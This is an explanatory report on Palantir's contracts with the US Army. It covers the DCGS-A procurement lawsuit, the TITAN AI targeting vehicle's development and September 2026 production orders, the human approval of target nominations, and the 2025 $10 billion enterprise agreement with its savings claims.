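# Palantir's TITAN contract and its 2025 enterprise agreement with the US Army

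## Palantir, the Army and the kinds of contract between them

Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software, has signed two large agreements with the US Army since 2024. According to *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024), the Army awarded Palantir $178.4 million on 6 March 2024 to build ten prototypes of TITAN, a vehicle-mounted ground station that uses AI to process sensor data and support targeting. On 31 July 2025 the Army and Palantir signed an enterprise agreement, a single contract that sets prices and terms for purchases across an organisation. It allows the Army and other agencies of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's commercial products over up to ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) described that sum as a maximum,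 not a commitment. Both deals followed a long argument over whether the Army should buy such software or have its own built.

### What Palantir sells

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded Palantir in 2003, according to AFP's *Palantir gets US Army contract worth up to $10 bln* (2025). The company first made software for US intelligence agencies working on counterterrorism, and governments still supplied 54% of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*.

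Large organisations tend to keep their data in separate systems with incompatible formats. An intelligence unit might hold written reports in one database, intercepted signals in another and satellite images in a third. Palantir's software connects to each of these and maps the records to the things they describe, so that a report and an image of the same vehicle appear together. Palantir calls this map the Ontology. Users can then search and view the combined data and run AI models on it. The customer supplies the data, and Palantir says it does not collect or sell any.

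Palantir has four main platforms. Foundry combines and manages data and lets customers build applications on it. Gotham, the defence and intelligence product, brings together data from many sensors and helps users plan missions. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects large language models made by other firms to a customer's data. Apollo delivers updates to the other three, including on computers outside the cloud.

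Soldiers mostly meet the software under military names:

- The Army Intelligence Data Platform lets intelligence units gather, analyse and distribute information. It runs on Foundry and Gotham, as Janes reported.
- Army Vantage holds data and dashboards on readiness, logistics and personnel, as described in the U.S. Army's *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'*.
- Maven Smart System, which the whole US military uses, displays battlefield data on a digital map and helps staff to identify and manage targets.
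- Next Generation Command and Control, a newer Army system for directing units, uses Foundry as part of a data layer that another defence technology company, Anduril, leads, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

Two of these, Vantage and Maven, have become hard for the Army to avoid. ExecutiveGov's *Army Directs Full Data Migration to Vantage to Boost Readiness, AI Integration* reports that a September 2025 memorandum required every Army command to move its business and readiness data to Vantage by March 2026. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

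### The dispute over DCGS-A

Palantir had military customers well before it won a leading place in Army intelligence. It told a federal court that it had supplied Gotham since 2010 to buyers including the Marine Corps, Special Operations Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Meanwhile, the Army relied mainly on its own system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), to process intelligence and weather data from many sensors and pass the results to units in the field.

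Some in the Army and in Congress said that DCGS-A cost too much and did not deliver what soldiers needed, and some soldiers found it too hard to use and looked for alternatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir wins bid to build Army intelligence system* (2019). Many of these critics came to favour Palantir. Senator John McCain put the Army's spending on developing DCGS-A at $3 billion.

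In 2014 the Army began to plan a replacement, DCGS-A Increment 2. MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation, studied the market and recommended a mixed approach of buying a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform, then adding further applications. In July 2015 the Army's own systems analysts also rated a mix of commercial and custom software highest. Yet in the same month an Army market research report concluded that the work "cannot be procured as a commercial product". It named three features that it said the market did not offer, but gave no supporting analysis.

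On 23 December 2015 the Army asked for bids to develop the system, intending to choose a single contractor. It proposed to reimburse the developer's costs, which requires a contractor to follow special federal accounting standards. Palantir sold finished software at a fixed price and had no such accounting. The company protested that the Army was planning to develop software that it could already buy.

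The protest rested on a provision of the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, at that time section 2377 of title 10 of the US Code. The provision tells agencies to meet their needs with commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". A commercial product, for this purpose, is broadly one of a type that private customers use and that its maker has sold or offered to the public, including versions with minor changes for government use. Before asking for bids on a sizeable contract, an agency must research the market. It must then use the findings to determine whether a commercial product

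- meets its requirements,
- could meet them after modification of the product, or
- could meet them if the agency changed the requirements to a reasonable extent.

The last item is demanding for buyers, since an agency cannot rule out commercial software just because it does not fit the specification as written.

The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears protests over federal contracts, rejected Palantir's protest in May 2016. Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on 30 June. The next day, six months after asking for bids, the government formally determined that the requirement was not commercial.

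Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir on 3 November 2016 in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Horn, 2016). She held that the Army had acted arbitrarily and capriciously because it never determined whether commercial products could do the job. The government had argued that Palantir was free to bid like anyone else and chose not to. Horn accepted that this was technically correct but thought it "somewhat disingenuous", because an offer of a finished product at a fixed price would not have met the terms of the solicitation. The government also warned that delay would hurt military analysts and commanders. Horn weighed this against the Army's own plans for a six-year contract and a long period of development, during which the existing system would stay in service. She permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under that solicitation and ordered it to comply with the statute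 before awarding any other contract for the same need.

The government appealed, arguing that the judge had invented statutory duties, such as a duty to "fully investigate" commercial options. The Federal Circuit upheld the ruling in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, decided on 7 September 2018 and made public six days later. The statute requires an agency to "determine" whether commercial products could meet its needs, and the court found that the Army had dismissed them without a reasoned explanation, despite repeated notice that they might be suitable. The judges accepted that no rule requires an agency to put its determination in writing, but said the record must contain enough for a court to review.

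Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the decision might prove one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents. However, the court dealt only with the choice between buying and building. It said expressly that it was not suggesting the Army must choose Palantir, and nothing in the ruling favours Palantir over another seller of commercial software.

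### The Army work that followed

The Army changed course before the appeal was over. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon, a long-established defence contractor, for a ten-year contract worth up to $876 million, according to Defense One's *Army announces long-awaited DCGS contract* (2018). The contract covered Capability Drop 1, a package of rugged laptops and software for intelligence analysts in smaller units. The Army wanted software that worked with weak or broken network connections and was much easier to use than the old system, according to the trade outlet C4ISRNET (2018).

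Both companies then had soldiers try their products and revised the software in response to their complaints. Usually, the government writes detailed requirements and picks a builder before there is a product to try. Palantir won in March 2019. Industry experts told the Los Angeles Times that no Silicon Valley software company had previously led a defence program of record, meaning one with its own line of funding from Congress. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2019 that Capability Drop 1 was replacing the older DCGS-A in Army battalions.

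The next stage, Capability Drop 2, was to replace the system's central store of intelligence data. Six companies bid, and the Army chose Palantir and the defence contractor BAE Systems to compete for orders worth up to $823 million over seven years (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army*). By February 2022, when Palantir received a $34 million order, the Army had renamed the product the Army Intelligence Data Platform (Defense News, 2022).

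The platform reached initial operating capability in 2023, but DOT&E judged in that year's report that the Army's test was inadequate for measuring performance, and urged proper operational testing as soon as possible. By October 2024 the Army was nevertheless sending the platform to intelligence units around the world, according to the U.S. Army's *Cloud-Based Intel Tool AIDP Rolls Out to Army Units Globally* (2024).

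### How the contracts work

TITAN began under an other transaction agreement, a contract outside the usual federal procurement rules. The military often uses these agreements for prototypes and to attract firms new to defence. According to Nesaw, the Army used one for TITAN so that it could draw on "non-traditional defense contractors".

The 2025 enterprise agreement sets the terms for later purchases. Each purchase under such a contract is called a task order or a delivery order. Some contracts of this type have several holders, who compete for each order, as Palantir and BAE did under Capability Drop 2. Others have only one holder. When the Army planned to give DCGS-A Increment 2 to a single developer, it argued that competition for each order would interrupt the work, raise the price and cause delays. Under a single-holder contract, rivals have to win at the start or wait for the contract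 to end.

The sum in the headline is usually the ceiling, the most that buyers may spend under the contract. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay, and total obligations can be far below the ceiling.

Suppose an office signs a ten-year contract with a stationer for pencils at $1 each, with a ceiling of $100. At signing, it has bought nothing. In the first year it orders three pencils, which obligates $3. In the second it places an order for up to six more, but obligates money for only two and never asks for the rest. It places no more orders, so it has spent $5 when the contract expires. A newspaper that reported a "$100 pencil contract" on the day of signing would have been correct about the ceiling, but not about what the office went on to spend.

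A contract's ceiling is a poor guide to what a company has earned from it. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Aug. 1, 2025* (2025), a list of new awards, includes an Air Force contract with MITRE that had a ceiling of almost $584 million and an obligation at signing of $103,511. When Bloomberg Government reported Palantir's Capability Drop 2 award, the first order under the company's $876 million contract for Capability Drop 1 had produced $16.3 million, less than 2% of the ceiling. That contract still had most of its ten years to run, so the early figure is weak evidence of its final cost.

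The size of the gap varies. In December 2024 Palantir announced an extension of its Vantage work worth $400.7 million over up to four years, with a ceiling of $618.9 million.

A prime contractor signs with the government, and a subcontractor works for the prime. If a government office bought $1 pencils through a furniture firm for $1.10 each, the furniture firm would be the prime, the pencil supplier would be the subcontractor, and the extra ten cents would be a pass-through fee. Resellers can also add these fees, and the U.S. Army cited removing them as one benefit of the enterprise agreement.

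A sole-source award is a purchase from one named supplier without competing offers. It needs a legal justification, commonly that only one responsible supplier exists and no other product will meet the need. An open invitation that attracts a single bid is a separate category. The Pentagon list describes one chemical management contract as "a competitive acquisition with one response received", and its entry for Palantir's enterprise agreement also records an invitation over the internet and one bid.

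The label can change between orders for the same software. In June 2025 the Army placed a five-month order for Army Intelligence Data Platform licences, worth up to $14.9 million, under the Capability Drop 2 contract. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contract records, lists that order as openly competed, with one bid. In March 2026 the Army placed a one-year order for Capability Drop 2 licences and field support, worth up to $38.7 million, under the enterprise agreement. HigherGov lists this order as sole-source, on the grounds that only one company could provide the product, but also labels it "full & open".

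## TITAN: what it does and how it went from prototype to production

TITAN is a vehicle, whereas most of what the Army buys from Palantir is software. Intelligence analysts take it into the field and use its built-in software, computers and communications equipment to find targets for long-range weapons. This work has traditionally relied on large, fixed sites that are vulnerable to attack, according to an Anduril statement in Soldier Systems' *Anduril to Deliver Hardware and Shelter Integration for Army’s TITAN Program*. Palantir designed TITAN to start up and shut down quickly so that a unit can leave before the enemy strikes back, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir wins contract for Army TITAN next-gen targeting system*.

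### From sensor to target

TITAN receives data from satellites, high-altitude sensors, aircraft, drones and sensors on the ground. Army officials explained the steps that follow to reporters in August 2026, in an account given by DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*:

1. AI software filters out data that does not match the kind of target the analyst wants.
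2. The software fuses what remains, which means that it combines data from different sensors into one estimate of what is where.
3. It nominates the likeliest targets, putting them forward for a person to consider.
4. An analyst approves or rejects each one.
5. Approved targets go to units that can strike them, and a commander decides whether to do so.

Suppose an analyst is looking for a rocket launcher. A satellite image shows forty trucks, any of which might be carrying one. An aircraft picks up a radio signal typical of rocket units but can place it only within a few hundred metres. Combining the two sources might narrow the forty trucks to two, which the software would nominate. The analyst might approve one and reject the other because it is parked beside a fuel depot and looks like a tanker.

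Major Dell Barnes, a product manager on the programme, compared the task to finding one needle in a basket of needles. He said that ten years ago an analyst had to look at every needle, but the software now removes the irrelevant ones first.

Palantir may not make the AI models that do this. The Army planned to tune existing models from across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for its own use, according to a summary of budget papers in HigherGov's *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD*. One source was Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme. The Army has not published which models TITAN runs, what data their developers trained them on, or how often they are wrong.

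The software may nominate something that is not a target, such as a civilian truck, or filter out something that is. The analyst's approval can catch only the first kind of error, because the analyst doesn't see what the software has filtered out. Judging the system would require error rates for both, and neither is public.

TITAN comes in two variants. The Advanced variant serves higher headquarters and sits on a medium-sized Army truck, which has more room for antennas and computers. It can receive data directly from satellites. The Basic variant is for lower-level units that move more often, and the Army first planned to put it on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured four-wheel-drive. It has no direct satellite link but can still get some data from space sensors (Albon, 2025, *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army*).

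The two variants take over the work of several older ground stations, each built for particular sensors or users. HigherGov lists four: the Operational Intelligence Ground Station, the Tactical Intelligence Ground Station, the Remote Ground Terminal and a vehicle for distributing data from the Advanced Miniaturized Data Acquisition System. The first two belong to DCGS-A, the system Palantir went to court over in 2016.

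### Who approves a target

Discussions of military AI usually distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before the system proceeds, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself within set limits and can step in. If an overloaded analyst doesn't review a target, the system proceeds with it only under the second arrangement.

Barnes said there would "always be a human on the loop" in TITAN's workflow. DefenseScoop gave the phrase its usual meaning, that the system can run on its own unless an analyst intervenes. But Barnes then said the analyst would "always be the approving authority" for any target sent to firing units, which describes a human in the loop.

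Both statements can be true of different stages. The software filters and fuses data without needing approval, though an analyst can intervene. The analyst must approve a target before it is sent onward. This reading fits Barnes's description of the work, which is better evidence than the label he chose.

Some official descriptions make TITAN sound more automatic. *TITAN* (2026), a military photo caption from DVIDS, says the system gives targeting information "directly to fires networks", which connect weapons units. Colonel Jonathan Lipscomb, the Army's project manager, credited it with "automated target nominations". Neither phrase contradicts Barnes, because a nomination comes before approval and a direct connection can be limited to approved targets.

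However, the evidence for a firm approval step comes from what one official told reporters. The Army has not published the rules built into the software, how long analysts spend on each nomination, or how many they reject. An analyst who approved every nomination within two seconds would meet the requirement as Barnes described it but would catch few mistakes.

### The competition with RTX

As with Capability Drop 1, the Army let two companies develop their products before choosing between them. In January 2021 it hired Palantir and Raytheon, now part of RTX, for a twelve-month design contest under an other transaction agreement (Higgins, 2021, *TITAN Brings Together Systems For Next Generation Intelligence Capabilities*). Each received $8.5 million. More than 140 intelligence analysts and maintainers helped refine the workflows and screens, and the Army reviewed both designs late that year.

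In 2022 each company won a further $36 million under a fixed-price agreement to build one Advanced prototype. The Army said it would compare the two prototypes at a final demonstration and then give the winner's to a unit in the field. Soldiers tried the systems in 2023, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence.

Palantir won the $178.4 million TITAN award in March 2024. It covered five Advanced and five Basic prototypes over 24 months, and the "integration of new critical technologies". Nesaw reported that the Army had evaluated the prototypes at the demonstration, but did not give scores or say why the Army preferred Palantir's.

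RTX was the world's third-largest contractor by defence revenue, and such companies normally lead military vehicle projects and hire software firms to help. TITAN reversed those roles by putting Palantir, a software company, in the lead. Palantir already led Capability Drop 1, but that did not involve building vehicles. Bryant Choung, a Palantir executive, told Breaking Defense that "we might be the first software prime". Some doubted that a software company could produce vehicles tough enough for a battlefield, according to Axios' *Palantir's AI-fueled TITAN trucks are rolling into U.S. Army hands*.

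Palantir worked with subcontractors on TITAN. "Palantir does not bend metal," said Akash Jain, who runs its US government business. Anduril had been designing the hardware since 2021. Northrop Grumman, a large defence contractor, led work on the enclosures, called shelters, that house the equipment on each vehicle, according to Design Development Today's *Northrop Grumman Partners to Advance Deep Sensing for the U.S. Army*. The Pentagon had already hired Northrop Grumman in 2020 to build two ground stations to demonstrate some of what TITAN would do, according to Strout (2020), *US Army to get two new ground station prototypes in 2022*. The other subcontractors were L3Harris, Pacific Defense, Sierra Nevada Corporation, Strategic Technology Consulting and World Wide Technology.

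### Ten prototypes

Accounts from March 2025 differ on how many systems the Army had received. Albon reported that Palantir had just delivered the first two, one of each variant. Axios reported three deliveries, the first in 2024 to the 1st Multi-Domain Task Force at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State.

Palantir most likely counted only the systems "of this phase", meaning those built under the March 2024 award. The third would then be the prototype from the competition, which the Army had promised to a unit. However, the U.S. Army's announcement of the 2024 delivery, *Army’s first TITAN ground station prototype delivered at JBLM*, describes that system as one of the ten prototypes in development, which suggests that it belonged to the new award.

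Soldiers asked for a TITAN that could fit more types of vehicles, and in 2025 the Army and its contractors spent three months adapting the Basic variant to the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light, open truck, according to Minadeo (2025), in *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN ISV prototype*.

By late August 2026 the Army had all ten prototypes. Barnes said that five were on medium trucks, three on Joint Light Tactical Vehicles and two on a utility version of the Infantry Squad Vehicle. But *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production* (Giangreco, 2026) reported that nine prototypes were in use, and GovCon Wire's *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* reported that the Army was keeping nine for operational use. If both figures are right, the Army kept nine of the ten in service, but it has not said what happened to the other.

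Palantir described its first deliveries as "on time and on budget". It expected to deliver all ten prototypes by 2026 and did so, although the Army has not published the date of the last delivery. In October 2025 the Army was preparing to make a production decision in the first half of 2026. It announced the first production orders on 1 September 2026, so the decision may have come slightly late.

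### The production orders of September 2026

The Army ordered eight systems, four of each variant, for delivery over 18 months. The orders total $192 million, of which Palantir receives $127 million and Anduril $65 million.

Palantir supplies the software and oversees manufacturing and delivery of the whole system. Anduril builds the vehicle-mounted hardware in Costa Mesa, California, and installs the power, cooling, control and operator equipment. Anduril was a subcontractor on the prototypes but now has its own order from the Army, though Palantir still leads the team. IC News' *Palantir to Deliver TITANs to Army* does not list Northrop Grumman or Pacific Defense among the production partners.

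Anduril's order came under its own enterprise agreement with the Army, signed in March 2026. No public source identifies the contract behind Palantir's order. Palantir called its award a "prime agreement", while GovCon Wire called both awards delivery orders. The term "delivery order" implies a larger contract, which could be Palantir's 2025 enterprise agreement, but there is not enough evidence to count the $127 million towards that agreement's $10 billion ceiling.

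Dividing the totals by the number of systems gives $17.8 million for each prototype ($178.4 million ÷ 10) and $24 million for each production system ($192 million ÷ 8). On these figures the price rose by about 35%, when one might expect a product to become cheaper after its development. But the two sums pay for different things:

- The prototype award included work on new technologies as well as the ten systems. It left out the $44.5 million that Palantir had received in the two earlier phases, and the Army funded some antenna and space-sensor development through a separate budget line, described in HigherGov's *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Adv Dev*.
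- The production orders also cover more than manufacturing. Palantir's award includes further new technologies and getting the systems to units, and the company will continue to maintain the existing prototypes.

Both figures also average two products of different sizes. The Army has not published how the $192 million divides between them. If an Advanced system cost twice as much as a Basic one, for example, the prices would be $32 million for each Advanced system and $16 million for each Basic.

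Officials have estimated that the Army might eventually buy 100 to 150 systems, which would cost between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion at $24 million each. But the Army has not committed to a number, and the price per system could change with larger orders.

### Evidence that it works

The Army based its case for production largely on feedback from soldiers. Lipscomb said the orders followed four years of prototyping with units in varied conditions. The feedback led to changes such as the version for the Infantry Squad Vehicle, and it is good evidence of whether analysts can use the system and want it. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a soldier who finds the screens clear may not be able to tell which targets the software missed.

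Lipscomb also said that TITAN "drastically reduces" the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but gave no figures. An Army official told Strout in 2020 that the time to deliver satellite data was falling from hours to minutes. He spoke after a trial with a stand-in ground station, before Palantir had a TITAN contract, so his remark supports the idea behind TITAN but isn't evidence about Palantir's product.

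The most demanding public trial was Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army exercise in the Mojave Desert shortly before the production orders. Officials said TITAN combined geospatial and signals intelligence during the exercise and made targeting more accurate. Systems spread across the training area also shared data through Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting equipment, which let them cover more targets together. According to Lipscomb, units were able to nominate and strike targets that came through the system. The Army did not publish how many targets TITAN found, how many nominations were wrong, or what baseline it used to judge accuracy.

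The exercise also exposed problems, which Lipscomb did not specify. He told reporters that some might lie in tactics and procedures, and asked how the Army could "change culture" so that units accept and process the technology's output. DefenseScoop called his answer vague. He may have meant that units hesitated to act on the software's nominations, which could reflect poor training or reasonable caution about a system whose error rates they did not know.

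A Palantir employee said there had been "a tremendous amount of testing" in Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks*, but there is no public independent assessment of the results. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, included TITAN on its oversight list and approved a test strategy for the prototyping phase in fiscal 2025. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry on TITAN and lists no evaluation of it. The report also doesn't name a TITAN test plan among those approved that year, although it leaves some classified plans unnamed. The contents of DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) show no TITAN entry either. The FY 2025 report covers the year to September 2025, so it could not have included the 2026 exercise.

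*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, the Government Accountability Office's July 2026 review of major weapons programmes, did not assess TITAN individually. GAO chooses programmes partly by cost, and TITAN is small compared with most of them, so its absence does not indicate success or failure. The review found that 18 of 40 programmes had immature technologies when they entered the Pentagon's fast-track route for prototypes and early fielding. TITAN used the same route, but GAO did not say whether TITAN's technologies were immature at entry.

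The Army's budget papers called for cybersecurity, electromagnetic and environmental tests, followed by a formal operational test before full-rate production. The eight systems ordered in September 2026 are an initial batch, and the Army expects to order more in fiscal 2027.

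## The 2025 enterprise agreement and the 75 contracts it replaces

The enterprise agreement combines work that the Army had spread over 75 contracts. It lets individual offices decide what to buy and when, whereas under TITAN the Army ordered a set number of vehicles.

### The terms

The agreement of 31 July 2025 is a fixed-price contract, according to the Pentagon's list of 1 August, so Palantir gets the agreed price for each item whatever its own costs. Defence agencies can place orders until 31 July 2035. Orders can total up to $10 billion, and the federal contract record, copied in HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039* (2025), shows a limit of $1 billion on any single order.

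The agreement requires the Army to buy a minimum amount. Danielle Moyer, executive director of the Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, confirmed this but did not disclose the figure, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*. The figure has not appeared in public notices or contract records since. The official award notice, copied in GovernmentContracts.us' *Enterprise Agreement (EA) for IT Commercial Solutions* (2025), gives only the ceiling and the first order's reference number. That order, for Army Forces Command, was worth just under $10 million in August 2025, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC25F0331* (2025). The Army may have used it to meet the minimum, but has not confirmed this.

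Once the Army has met the minimum, it never has to use the contract again, Moyer said in DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*. It would be harder to stop using the software, because the Army would have to find a replacement and move its data.

The Army also promised to reassess the arrangement every 18 to 24 months. Counting from the award, the first review is due between the end of January and the end of July 2027.

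### Which contracts moved, and when

Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 of the 75 contracts. The Army called the other 60 "related contracts" in its announcement, and Moyer described them as subcontracts.

The Army has not published a list of the 75 contracts, and the number may be approximate. Before the award, the Army wrote of "over 75" separate procurement actions in a notice copied by BidNet Direct, a website that republishes government tenders. Moyer also said the Army does not always know which software firms its contractors have hired, so it may have missed some subcontracts.

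Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army Intelligence Data Platform and Army Vantage would move to the agreement, along with "much smaller projects" (Nextgov's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger*). They did not all move on the day of signing. Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS* lists 20 orders between 31 July and 30 December 2025. The first six characters of each order number identify the contracting office, and the list includes eight offices.

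The Army seems to have moved programmes to the enterprise agreement as their existing purchases ran out. Its June 2025 order for five months of intelligence platform licences was due to expire late that year. On 12 December the same contracting office placed a $9.2 million order under the agreement, although the list does not give the order's purpose.

The Army is not a party to the 60 subcontracts, so it cannot simply transfer them to itself. Garciga said the Army was "making it so folks have to use the enterprise agreement to buy the software". He probably meant that the Army would buy the licences itself and pass them to the contractors, or have the contractors buy them at the Army's price. No public record matches particular orders to the subcontracts, so outsiders cannot tell how many have moved to the enterprise agreement.

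### Why the Army wanted a single contract

According to the Army's notice, separate offices duplicated work by each running their own solicitations, negotiations, changes and licence renewals with the same company. Moyer suggested that the Army had also bought the same product at different prices, and Garciga said that intermediaries could "bump our cost up considerably". Another official, Gabe Chiulli, said that offices sometimes bought too many licences because they had to guess how much their needs would grow over a long contract.

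These problems are plausible for an organisation of the Army's size, but officials gave no examples of the prices it had paid. The Army was already buying directly from Palantir on 15 of the 75 contracts, the prime contracts, so any savings on pass-through fees have to come from the other 60, whose total value the Army has not published.

Resellers handled some government sales of Palantir software. In May 2025 the State Department bought licences and support worth up to $4.5 million from Thundercat Technology, according to HigherGov's *NNG15SD26B-19AQMM25F0725*. The record does not show how much of the price Thundercat kept.

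Before the 2025 agreement, the Defense Department's Enterprise Software Initiative (DoD ESI) had already tried to set common terms by negotiating a department-wide purchase agreement for Palantir's licences, maintenance and services, with free training courses for licence buyers. SAM Daily's *Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA) Modification to existing FFP order* (2024) records that the Army was still using such an agreement in May 2024, when it changed an existing order under it. The Army has not explained why that arrangement failed to prevent the duplication. One possible reason is that offices were free to ignore it.

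### How buying works now

The agreement's price list separates products from services and gives unit prices for different quantity ranges. Moyer compared it to an à la carte menu. Previously, she said, the Army might ask for a whole capability under a single price and end up paying for tools it did not use.

One team manages the agreement and delegates authority to place orders. An office that wants software chooses the items and quantities it needs. According to *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), an Army article about the Army's enterprise contracts in general, the office must then either select Palantir through a competition or get approval for a sole-source purchase. After that it can order at the agreed prices without further negotiation, and it pays no fee for using the contract.

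Discounts grow with the total that all the offices buy. Moyer said that when purchases in a year reached a certain level, the Army might negotiate a discount for the following year or a "true up", an adjustment to match actual use. The Army has not published the prices, quantity ranges or discount sizes. Moyer also mentioned clauses that would match Palantir's commercial prices, but she was describing enterprise agreements generally and did not say this one has them.

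The following illustration uses invented prices. An office expects to need 100 one-year licences, which Palantir sells for $1,000 each. A reseller adds 10%.

| How the office buys | Licences | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the reseller | 100 | $1,100 | $110,000 |
| Directly from Palantir | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Directly, with a 5% volume discount | 100 | $950 | $95,000 |
| With the discount, buying only what it needs now | 60 | $950 | $57,000 |

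The office's bill falls by $53,000. Removing the reseller accounts for $10,000 of that and the discount for $5,000. The remaining $38,000 comes from buying fewer licences, and the office will have to spend some of it later if its needs grow as expected. If the reseller had also installed the software or trained the users, the office would have to pay someone else for that work, reducing the saving further.

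### Army Vantage before and after

Army Vantage is the clearest public example of a programme that moved to the agreement. Palantir has supplied the programme's software since December 2019 under a contract worth up to $458 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Army asks industry for best acquisition approach for Vantage data platform re-compete*.

The Army originally planned to have several suppliers, not just Palantir, compete for orders on Vantage's successor, Army Data Platform 2.0. It asked companies for advice on the successor in November 2023. By early 2025, Vantage had about 45,000 active users, and the Army expected to award the first contracts for the successor that year (DefenseScoop's *Army finalizing contracting approach for scaled-up version of enterprise data platform*). David Markowitz, the Army's chief data and analytics officer, said that having several suppliers would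 help the Army get "kind of a fair price".

On 13 December 2024, the Army awarded Palantir the $400.7 million extension. HigherGov's *Army Vantage, Sole Source, Follow-on, PEO EIS ARDAP* (2024) describes a one-year deal followed by six optional six-month periods. The Army would pay the full sum only if it used every option. It justified buying from Palantir without competition by saying that the company owned the rights to the software and had no authorised resellers.

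On 26 March 2025 the Army put the successor on indefinite hold while it reviewed its strategy, according to HigherGov's *Amendment 2* (2024). The Army signed the enterprise agreement four months later.

The Army then let the Vantage contract end after its first year. It had obligated $103.4 million by the time the contract expired on 15 December 2025, according to Voidly's *CONT_AWD_W519TC25C0008_9700_-NONE-_-NONE-*, a copy of the federal spending record. Four days before the contract expired, the Army placed a one-year order for Vantage under the enterprise agreement. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0012* (2025) lists the order at $68.9 million, with no options to extend it beyond 15 December 2026. Federal Compass lists only $21.2 million, but Voidly's copy of the spending record, updated in February 2026, gives the same figure as HigherGov.

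On these figures, the Army obligated about a third less for the second year. This could reflect a better price, but there are other explanations:

- The old contract may have included services that the new order does not.
- Other offices may now be paying for some of their own use of Vantage through separate orders.
- The Army may have bought fewer licences, or put off buying some until later.

A drop in use is unlikely to be the reason, because the Army was requiring every command to move its data to Vantage. The price per user would answer the question, but the Army has not published it for either year.

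Little changed for soldiers using the software. In April 2026, more than 300 people took part in a competition to build AI tools on Vantage, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers don't wait for AI, they build it*. The Army's options as a buyer changed more. It had planned to bring in rival suppliers during Palantir's extension. It now renews with Palantir through orders under the agreement, and the competition for a successor is on hold.

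### The $5.3 billion savings estimate

In March 2026 the Army estimated that its first enterprise contracts could save "up to $5.3 billion" over their lifetimes. Lynch gives this figure for 14 contracts, not just Palantir's, that the Army had awarded over the previous eight months to replace 118 older ones.

The article does not name the 14, but Palantir's agreement is almost certainly among them, as it was the first of its kind and falls within the eight months. If the Army counted contracts the same way each time, Palantir's 75 make up nearly two-thirds of the 118. Palantir's share of the savings could be quite different, because one large contract can be worth more than dozens of small ones.

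The savings estimate covers "the life" of the contracts, which is up to ten years for Palantir's. The Army did not give the length of the others. If all the contracts lasted ten years, the savings would average $530 million a year.

The Army also gave no baseline for the savings. It might have compared new and old prices for the same number of licences, or counted licences it no longer expects to buy. It might also have included the staff time it saves by negotiating less. Each choice would give a different total.

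Any estimate of the savings also depends on how much the Army expects to spend. If the agreement cut Palantir's prices by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, agencies that spent the full $10 billion would save $2.5 billion, because the same software would have cost $12.5 billion at the old prices. If they spent $2 billion, they would save $500 million. An estimate that assumed spending up to the ceilings would therefore be far too high if orders fell well short of them.

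There is no public audit of the estimate, and the Army has not published enough for anyone else to test it. According to the GAO, federal agencies reported saving about $4.6 billion through better management of software licences between 2014 and May 2025. The Army expects to save more than that from 14 contracts. This forecast is ambitious but could still be right, since the contracts may be large and may cover more than licences.

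### The Army's wider change in buying

Four months before the Palantir deal, the Army cancelled a planned competition also valued at $10 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) suggested that the timing was a sign of a deliberate change in strategy.

The cancelled contract, Modern Software Development, was for different work. MeriTalk's *Army Cuts $10B Software Development Contract* reports that it would have paid companies to write custom software and to modify or integrate existing programs. The Army paused it in February 2025 to check that it matched the Trump administration's priorities, and dropped it on 27 March without asking for bids (Washington Technology's *Army nixes planned $10B agile software development contract* (2025)). There is no evidence that the Army moved the money to Palantir, and both $10 billion figures were ceilings rather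 than committed funds. The hold on Army Data Platform 2.0, announced a day before the cancellation, is more relevant to Palantir because that competition could have given rivals a share of the work on Vantage.

Garciga said the Army had been working on the new approach since November 2024, before either decision, and that the administration's push to change how the government buys software had sped up the work. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had similarly negotiated discounts with companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe (Washington Technology's *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army*). Large contracts with a single supplier also exist outside software. The Pentagon list that included Palantir's agreement has a 20-year contract with RTX, worth up to $50 billion, for military systems, spare parts and services.

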